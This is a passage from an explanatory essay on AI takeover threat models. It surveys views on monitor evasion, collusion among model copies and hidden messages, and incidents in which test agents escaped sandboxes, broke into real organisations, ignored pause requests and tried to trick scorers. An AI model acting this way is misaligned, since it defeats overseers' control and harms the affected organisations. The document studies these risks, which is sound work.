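Grace also disputes the idea that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. In chess, at least, the human range is wide. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and AI took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur play to beating the world champion.

Her figures on pay are weaker evidence than they look. An engineer who saves a company millions may receive only a small rise, so a salary shows how much of the benefit the employee kept rather than how much intelligence achieved. Grace makes a related point about AI, which is that the proceeds of its work usually go to its owners. That would slow down an AI that tried to gain power by honest work, but not one that stole money or persuaded its owners to spend theirs as it wished.

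These doubts are strongest for a lone superintelligence that is somewhat cleverer than any person, and much weaker for Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs form something like a society of their own. Grace herself says that individual AIs should not be expected to match a society's achievements unless they are on the scale of one. She thinks the result probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they direct towards taking power. They probably can't take over the world if they are together slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they match a million human civilisations. Karnofsky's estimate and the lower one based on Llama both lie between these extremes, where her argument gives no clear answer.

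titotal, the physicist who analysed Yudkowsky's apple, has a different reason to doubt that AI will be able to take over. Developers remove the faults that matter for an AI's ordinary work, but nobody corrects its faults at conquering the planet. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, and they never cost him a game. An AI could be brilliant at programming and just as deluded about people. titotal also expects specialised AIs to beat a single general one, as a relay team made up of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the world's best triathlete. A program would manage the specialists, and people could replace that manager if it misbehaved.

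However, companies have good reasons to train AI in most of the skills a takeover would need. An AI that ran a multinational company would have to plan, negotiate, protect its computers, direct engineers and manage a large organisation. General-purpose models have also tended to improve in many fields at once, though their abilities are still uneven. Leading models now forecast about as well as professionals, but in 2025 they gave beginners in a laboratory no clear advantage. An AI with such gaps could hire people for the work it was bad at, or choose a plan that avoided that work, but it would fail if it had a gap where it didn't suspect one.

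### Whether AIs would work together

Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would agree on a common plan, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But an AI that proposes a rebellion to a stranger might be writing to an AI that is loyal to its owner, or to an account set up by a human investigator. Any method that lets AIs recognise fellow rebels might also help people find them.

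The AIs may also have conflicting goals. titotal says that an AI trying to fill the universe with paperclips would be the enemy of one trying to fill it with staplers. An AI that expects a more powerful rival to appear soon might attack early, even with a poor chance of success, and its failure would warn humanity. Lermen agrees that competition would force a capable AI to act quickly, but he finds this more worrying because people would have less time to notice the AI. Both could be right about different AIs. Those that attacked too early would alert people, leaving less time for AIs that were nearly strong enough to succeed.

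Copies of one model avoid some of these difficulties. They run on the same parameters, so a goal built in by training would probably appear in every copy. A few developers supply most of the world's AI, and a rebellion might need only one widely used model. But each copy gets different instructions and sees different things, and nobody knows how much loyalty a shared origin would produce. AIs can coordinate on a task without permission. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in one real break-in.

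If some AIs rebelled, others might defend humans. titotal imagines 1,000 safe AIs for every rogue one, all equally powerful, so that making every AI more powerful would not help the rogue. Barak and Edelman similarly expect humans to defend themselves using AI tools with short-term goals. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AIs on all sides preferred one another to their owners. He thinks the danger depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

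Lermen thinks this defence is weak even if people assign some AIs to watch the others, because there would be too much activity to monitor. A rogue AI might trick the monitors into ignoring their instructions, or the monitors might take its side. AIs might also hide messages inside innocent-looking text.

How much protection AI monitors provide depends mostly on whether loyalty varies from one AI to another. Suppose that each of 1,000 monitors has an independent 99 per cent chance of being loyal. About ten will be disloyal, and the other 990 can report them. If all 1,000 are instead copies of one model with a 99 per cent chance of being loyal, there is a 1 per cent chance that every monitor is disloyal and none reports anything. Using models from different developers would reduce that danger, although developers learn from one another and use similar methods.

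Even loyal defenders may have the harder job, since they have to protect every important computer while an attacker needs only one way in. But they can work openly, use far more computing power and ask a system's owners to repair it. Grace expects an AI acting alone to have its clearest advantage over people with AI tools when the situation changes rapidly. She thinks the delay from using a tool hardly matters on a large task such as a scientific project.

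### The conquistadors

A weaker attacker can also gain strength by finding allies among its opponents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests to argue that a small AI might take over the world in the same way.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city to an uprising and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised to come in peace, then ambushed and captured the emperor.

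Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, and disease played no part in his success.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a tiny share of the world's resources and little knowledge of the place it is attacking. Its technology and cunning have to be better than its opponents', but not by much. It doesn't have to be united either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war of its own.

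Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of these victories. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken Mexico. He guesses that the rest came from shrewd strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. This makes the comparison with AI less direct, because no AI has any experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for that experience.

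Historians object to the way he frames the question. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it "misleading" to ask how a few Spaniards defeated great empires. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck discusses, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because the newcomers were useful in a war against the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, another of the historians, now regrets writing of "native allies", since it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. In the final battle for the city, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of their own side.

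The role of disease is also in dispute. Smallpox killed many people on every side before the last assault on Tenochtitlan. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. The books that Dyck reviews also give disease less weight than popular accounts do, but they emphasise Indigenous politics instead of Spanish cunning. Albuquerque's success does not settle how much disease mattered, because he took ports and did not topple the empires behind them.

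The sample also leaves out expeditions that went badly. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures, but Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

The historians' version doesn't make an AI takeover any less plausible. If it is right, an invader can win with a modest advantage when its opponents are already fighting one another and some of them think they can use the invader. Many of the peoples who fought beside the Spaniards got the end of Aztec rule they wanted, and only later found that the Spaniards would break their promises and rule them too. Kokotajlo suggests an equivalent for AI, in which people with AI advisers fight other people and win, and by the end the advisers are effectively in charge. This would require a serious conflict among humans, with people on one side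 willing to give an AI a great deal of influence to win it.

### Recruiting people

Lee doubts that an AI could win over enough people to help it. He thinks the idea of superhuman persuasion is mistaken because people listen mainly to those they trust, and more readily face to face than by phone or in writing. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. He also thinks that if it asked a company's employees a series of oddly specific questions, the company would notice and tell them to stop answering.

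Evidence from June 2026 makes his general point harder to defend. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so being an AI evidently did not put it at much of a disadvantage.

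Getting someone to give to a good cause is still very different from getting them to betray an employer or hide a computer from the police. Most people would refuse, but if an AI approached a million strangers and only one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers. If one in 1,000 reported it, however, the authorities would receive 1,000 complaints. They might dismiss these as ordinary fraud, as they do many others. The AI could also avoid the problem by asking for something harmless without telling its helpers what it was for.

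### A plan with many steps

Ball could accept much of this and still expect a takeover to fail, because his confidence rests on the combination of obstacles.

Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. This supports Ball, but twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

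1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The calculation can therefore support either side, depending on how many attempts the AI gets. Both results also change a great deal if failures have consequences or the steps are related:

| Assumption | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every step and attempt is independent | 11% | 90% |
| Each failure halves the chance of the next attempt | 11% | 20% |
| The AI is either strong (95% per step) or weak (65%), with equal probability | 31% | 62% |
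| One underlying ability, which the AI has with 80% probability, decides every step | 80% | 80% |

If each failure alerts people and halves the AI's chance of succeeding on the next attempt, its total chance of success would not rise above about 20 per cent, however many times it tried. If people shut the AI down completely after its first failure, its chance stays at the original 11 per cent.

Related steps affect the two columns in opposite ways. When several steps need the same skill, successes tend to come together, which makes a single attempt more likely to work than Ball's reasoning suggests. But failures come together too, so if the first attempt failed for lack of some ability, the twentieth probably will as well.

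Attempts can also fail without raising suspicion, as when an investor turns down a proposal. If the AI could retry each failed step once undetected, its chance of completing each of the ten steps would rise from 80 to 96 per cent, and its chance of completing the whole plan from 11 to 66 per cent. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for steps that people would notice, such as an attack on a power station, than for steps that look like ordinary business.

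The number of steps also depends partly on how the plan is described. "Build a factory" could count as one step or as fifty. Splitting the ten steps into twenty while leaving the chance of each at 80 per cent reduces the plan's overall chance of success from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent, although the plan is the same. To avoid this error, an estimate would have to give the smaller steps higher chances.

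Because the chances at each step multiply, modest precautions could also help defenders a lot. If better security and closer checks reduced the AI's chance at each of ten independent steps from 80 to 70 per cent, its chance of completing the plan would fall from 11 to about 3 per cent. If the AI instead improved from 80 to 90 per cent at each step, its chance of completing the plan would rise to 35 per cent.

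## What each kind of harm would require

The number and difficulty of the steps in a plan depend on its aim. Breaking into one company's computers is far easier than ruling the world. People call both outcomes dangerous, so they can easily mistake a good argument that a superintelligence couldn't do one for an argument that it couldn't do the other.

### Kinds of harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild enough of civilisation for a viable human future. In permanent disempowerment, people may remain numerous and even prosperous. The paper is a conceptual preprint from October 2026 that reports no experiments and estimates no probabilities. It can help show what someone making a claim about AI would have to prove, but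 not whether the claim is true.

With two lesser harms added, there are five outcomes, which differ in what people have left:

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can they rebuild? | Do they keep control of their future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage | Nearly all | Yes | Yes |
| Mass-casualty catastrophe | Most or some | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible collapse | Some | No | Possibly |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | Possibly | No |
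| Extinction | No | No | No |

The number of deaths does not determine which row a harm belongs in. A disaster that killed billions would belong in the second row if the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves, while permanent disempowerment might involve no deaths.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

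Here Q is the chance that people avoid all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, Q is 95 per cent, and the chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe is 2 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is then 0.5 per cent, and the total risk of a permanent outcome is 2.5 per cent. In this example, preventing every catastrophe would remove only a fifth of the total risk.

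### Local damage

An AI can do local damage if it has access to something that matters and uses it harmfully. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability.

The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents being tested in July got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

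Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. They had misunderstood the test, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, and so the effort did not improve their scores.

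After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's harmful code ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, but it was assessing its own product.

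AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

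The systems that did all this made mistakes about basic facts. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, and Claude mistook real companies for parts of an exercise. Limited knowledge, which Ball treats as an obstacle to a dangerous AI, was one of the causes of the harm here.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could take over. The testers had removed or reduced the usual safeguards, and the agents were running on other people's computers. OpenAI and AISI could stop the activity by ending the test runs. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. None of the three cases shows that an agent could earn a lasting income, run a factory or keep its gains once people tried to remove it.

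People were slow to notice, which is less reassuring. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. A team saw some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

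Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. The agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company gave AI more of its work, they could come to control the company and the development of its next models. By then, she suggests, governments and armed forces might depend on those models so heavily that the agents could seize power by force.

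Cotra's percentage has no clear scale, and the remaining steps differ from those the agents completed. The agents would have to stay hidden for a long time from people looking for them, and then overcome governments. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. If that would have prevented the attack, the incident is as much evidence of poor precautions as of the power of AI. But Cotra also points out that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, so their discovery doesn't show that people would have caught agents that were trying to hide.

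The attack also provides some evidence about how well agents cooperate. Cotra reports that agents often helped one another when doing so didn't help with their own tasks, and that several ended their own runs early to gather information for the group. But OpenAI reports that agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They cooperated well enough to do damage, but a takeover would probably require much better discipline.

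### Mass-casualty catastrophe

To kill thousands or millions of people, an AI needs a physical means of doing so, such as a weapon, a pathogen or the failure of a system they depend on. It does not have to survive the disaster or govern anyone afterwards. It does not need a goal of its own, because a person can supply the motive, the money and the physical labour. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system with little autonomy could assist such a person, and that a single action could have serious consequences without long planning.

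Much simpler technology has already caused or nearly caused disasters on this scale. In 1984 gas leaking from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles when it had detected only sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Even an AI less intelligent than a human could help start a nuclear war by making the same error, if the officers using it trusted it more than Petrov trusted his equipment.

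Widespread use of the same AI would add another danger. Hospitals, banks and power companies now make different mistakes at different times, so one can often help when another fails. If they all relied on one model, a single fault could affect them all at once. People could still repair this failure, unless it also damaged what they needed for the repairs.

No AI has yet caused a mass-casualty catastrophe, and the evidence on whether one could is indirect. The 2025 biology trial found no clear advantage for beginners who used AI in the laboratory. The 2026 break-ins show that agents can enter some organisations' computers unaided, but cutting off a city's electricity for long enough to kill people is much harder than reading a company's database. The case for concern rests more on how little capability a catastrophe would require than on this evidence, and Ball himself accepts that some malicious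 uses of AI may be catastrophic.

### Extinction

Killing every human is much harder than killing most of them, because people live on every continent, some in remote villages, and some could manage without modern infrastructure. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

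His team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They excluded any disaster that left survivors and examined three possible causes of extinction.

The team first considered nuclear war. They thought some people would most likely survive the explosions, radiation and cold even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that the nine nuclear powers own. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

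Vermeer's team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer calculates that a disease with a death rate of 99.99 per cent would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.99994 per cent of 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The team thought an engineered threat might come close to this, but that an AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

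The third was climate change. The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise the production of a few hundred million tonnes of them and hide it from international monitors, which would be difficult with an industry of that size.

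Two of the three scenarios therefore left extinction possible, though very hard to bring about. Vermeer adds that none of them could happen by accident. The team also identified four things that an AI would need, without any one of which it would fail:

1. It has to set itself the objective of causing extinction.
2. It has to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It has to persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
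4. It has to keep going without people to support it, because some would survive the first disaster.

The first item concerns motive, while the other three concern ability. None requires omniscience, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The fourth is especially hard to meet because the AI would need machines to replace the workers who keep its computers running. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the report found that AI alone is currently unlikely to cause human extinction. It adds that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

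Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends precautions that would help in any case, such as having fewer nuclear weapons, improving pandemic monitoring and investing in AI safety research.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. When the German air force bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI could similarly gain control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could take its time and bring about extinction by any means it chose.

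This reply points to a gap in the study. The survivors in RAND's study are hard to kill largely because they are free to hide, isolate themselves and rebuild, and people under an AI's control might not be. With more time, the AI could also meet the fourth requirement more easily, by keeping workers alive until it had machines to replace them.

But the AI would still have to gain control first, which Ball considers almost impossible. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army when it bombed Rotterdam, and it needed soldiers and officials to hold the country afterwards. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI that planned to cause extinction slowly would have to prevent any such rescue until it had finished.

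The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined. Such an AI might well find others, which is a good reason to distrust a firm conclusion that extinction is nearly impossible. But this gives little support to any particular estimate of the danger, because nobody can estimate how difficult an unknown method would be.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

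An AI would not have to seize control if people gave it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without an abrupt takeover.

Their argument begins with why these institutions serve people at all. People have some explicit control, since citizens can vote and customers can refuse to buy. But much of their control is a by-product of institutions needing people. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for defence has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue. If AI did the work, the government could get its revenue from the owners of the machines and would lose some of its reason to care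 about everyone else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen in each area. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, material made by AI changes which ideas spread, and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective state bureaucracy with no real place for democratic participation. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, people who lose their jobs have less money to spend on political campaigns, and their votes matter less if they learn about politics mainly from systems they can't check.

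Humans could gradually lose control to AI without any single AI being superintelligent, hostile or even aware that it is gaining power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that this could happen even if developers prevented AI from seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the necessary level of AI competence as "variable".

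That label may make the requirement seem lower than it is. The full argument depends on AI being good enough and cheap enough to replace people in nearly all important work. If people were still needed for a few jobs that all other work depended on, those workers would have strong bargaining power, though they might use it only for themselves. The doubts about automation that Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor raise therefore also matter here. Takeover and gradual disempowerment both require a great deal of ability, but for gradual disempowerment it can be spread across millions of ordinary systems that people have chosen to install.

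Competition might lead people to keep installing AI systems even if they disliked the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money and seems sensible. Once AI sets the pace of an operation, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills needed to take the work back, and eventually they cannot remove the AI without risking collapse.

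States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future funded by taxes on AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have paid for extensive public services while giving citizens little say in who rules them. They therefore illustrate disempowerment better than the paper suggests, because people can be comfortable and still have little power. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. The paper recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, and Norway's example suggests acting early could make a difference.

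Jedlička mainly objects that nobody in these scenarios fights back. He thinks the scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and leave out how people resist or redirect it. They include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as the link between lost income and lost political influence, but not feedback that slows it down. In reality, workers strike, voters elect parties that promise restrictions, and governments change the law. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as opening a door that people then decide whether to go through.

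Kulveit and colleagues' argument contains a partial answer to this, because many forms of resistance work only while institutions need people. A strike has no effect on an employer that no longer needs the strikers. But early in the process, when most people still have jobs and votes, resistance can be very effective, so the outcome depends on whether they see the danger before they lose the means to act on it. Gradual change makes the danger harder to see, since there may be no single day when the loss becomes obvious.

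Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail and all withdraw their money, it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could also produce protests, bans or conflict between countries long before AI could replace everyone. He calls this kind of sudden disruption a "social singularity". Such reactions make gradual disempowerment less likely, but they don't make the future safer, because a frightened government might restrict AI or might rush to build more of it before a rival does.

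Another objection is that AI systems that did what their users wanted could help people stay in charge. Citizens could ask these systems which laws would protect their influence, and have the systems watch for signs that it was declining. This would remove much of the ignorance that makes gradual change dangerous. It would do less about competition, because a company's AI might correctly advise that everyone would be better off if all companies kept human managers, but that the company would lose money if it were the only one to do so.

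It is also unclear whether everyone would lose power or only most people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that before people compete directly with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants, so the winners at that stage would still include humans. If the owners of the most capable systems kept control of them, a small group could rule everyone else. That might be just as bad for the majority, but humans would still direct the future, and the remedies would involve ownership and law more than the goals of AI.

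The permanence of the loss is the hardest part of the claim to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people constantly delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or replace whoever decides. A passenger who lets a pilot fly the plane has not lost control of where to live. For delegation to AI to become permanent disempowerment, people would also have to lose every realistic way of reversing it. No society has gone through this, so the evidence comes from comparisons, such as with the oil states, and from extrapolating present trends. This evidence can show how people might lose influence, but most losses of political power in history have eventually ended, often because rulers died, quarrelled or came to need the people they ruled. An AI-run state might have none of these weaknesses.

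## How fast AI can improve itself

People who expect an AI takeover within a few years have to explain how AI would become so much more capable so quickly. They usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a more capable one. If this process kept accelerating and produced very large gains in a short time, it would be an intelligence explosion.

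Human-level AI is the natural starting point, because by definition it could do AI research about as well as a capable person. This research would avoid many of the obstacles Ball describes, because improving software doesn't require a new factory and a company can run a better program almost immediately on the computers it already owns.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level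 AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

### From Good to current models

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design an even better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That conclusion does not follow from his argument. If the first redesign added 10 points to some measure of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

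Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it in 2001. In 2008 he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovators who learned from one another, which would make such a lead unlikely.

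Bostrom put the argument into a simple equation in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. An AI that works on itself applies more optimization power as it becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially.

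Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others require growth faster than exponential, or no human involvement (METR, July 2026). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more narrowly whether AI would keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

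### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work the same computers can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. A simple model of progress is

growth rate of S = Rᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

The growth rate is a percentage, like an interest rate. The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the level of the software halves the growth rate that the same effort achieves.

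While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research on the same computers, so R is proportional to S. In units that make them equal,

growth rate of S = Sᵃ × S⁻ᵇ = Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. Chan and colleagues use a model of this form, with a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. These are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. Since a − b is 0.39, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·³⁹, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. The table compares this with a case in which a and b are equal and one in which their values are swapped:

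| Case | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.40, b = 1.01 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 16 days | 17 months |
| a = b | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| a = 1.01, b = 1.40 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 39 months | 12.6 years |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times better. In the first case, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that once took a year takes about five weeks. In the last case, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and the same improvement takes more than a decade, which gives people that long to respond.

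The value of 1.40 for a looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. But the ratio a/b matters more than either number, since it determines whether progress accelerates. If a is 1 and b is lowered to keep the same ratio, the pace still increases tenfold, in about 23 months instead of 17.

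The ratio is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas, the plausible range includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years their data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Their measure of effort includes computing power as well as labour, so the ratio for labour alone would be lower.

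### A fixed supply of computing power

AI systems doing research would also have to run experiments, which take computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

Suppose thinking can't replace experiments, and the available computers limit research effort. If research effort reaches this limit after four doublings in the first case above, R stops growing and only the S⁻ᵇ in the formula still changes. Each doubling then takes about twice as long as the one before. The fifth takes 2.5 months, the sixth 5 months and the ninth 41 months. Together, all nine take 7.7 years instead of 17 months.

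Nobody knows how closely this resembles real AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power used in experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, much depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to remain useful. If so, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, as they already do for some questions, computing power is a much weaker limit.

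A fixed supply of computing power can also cap an AI's abilities directly. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the AI's capability, A is the efficiency of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. Under this formula, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 leaves C at T², or 10,000.

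The example exaggerates a real pattern. One study the paper cites found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements seem to need large computers. But developers may have found these because they were building larger computers, and they might look for a different kind if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

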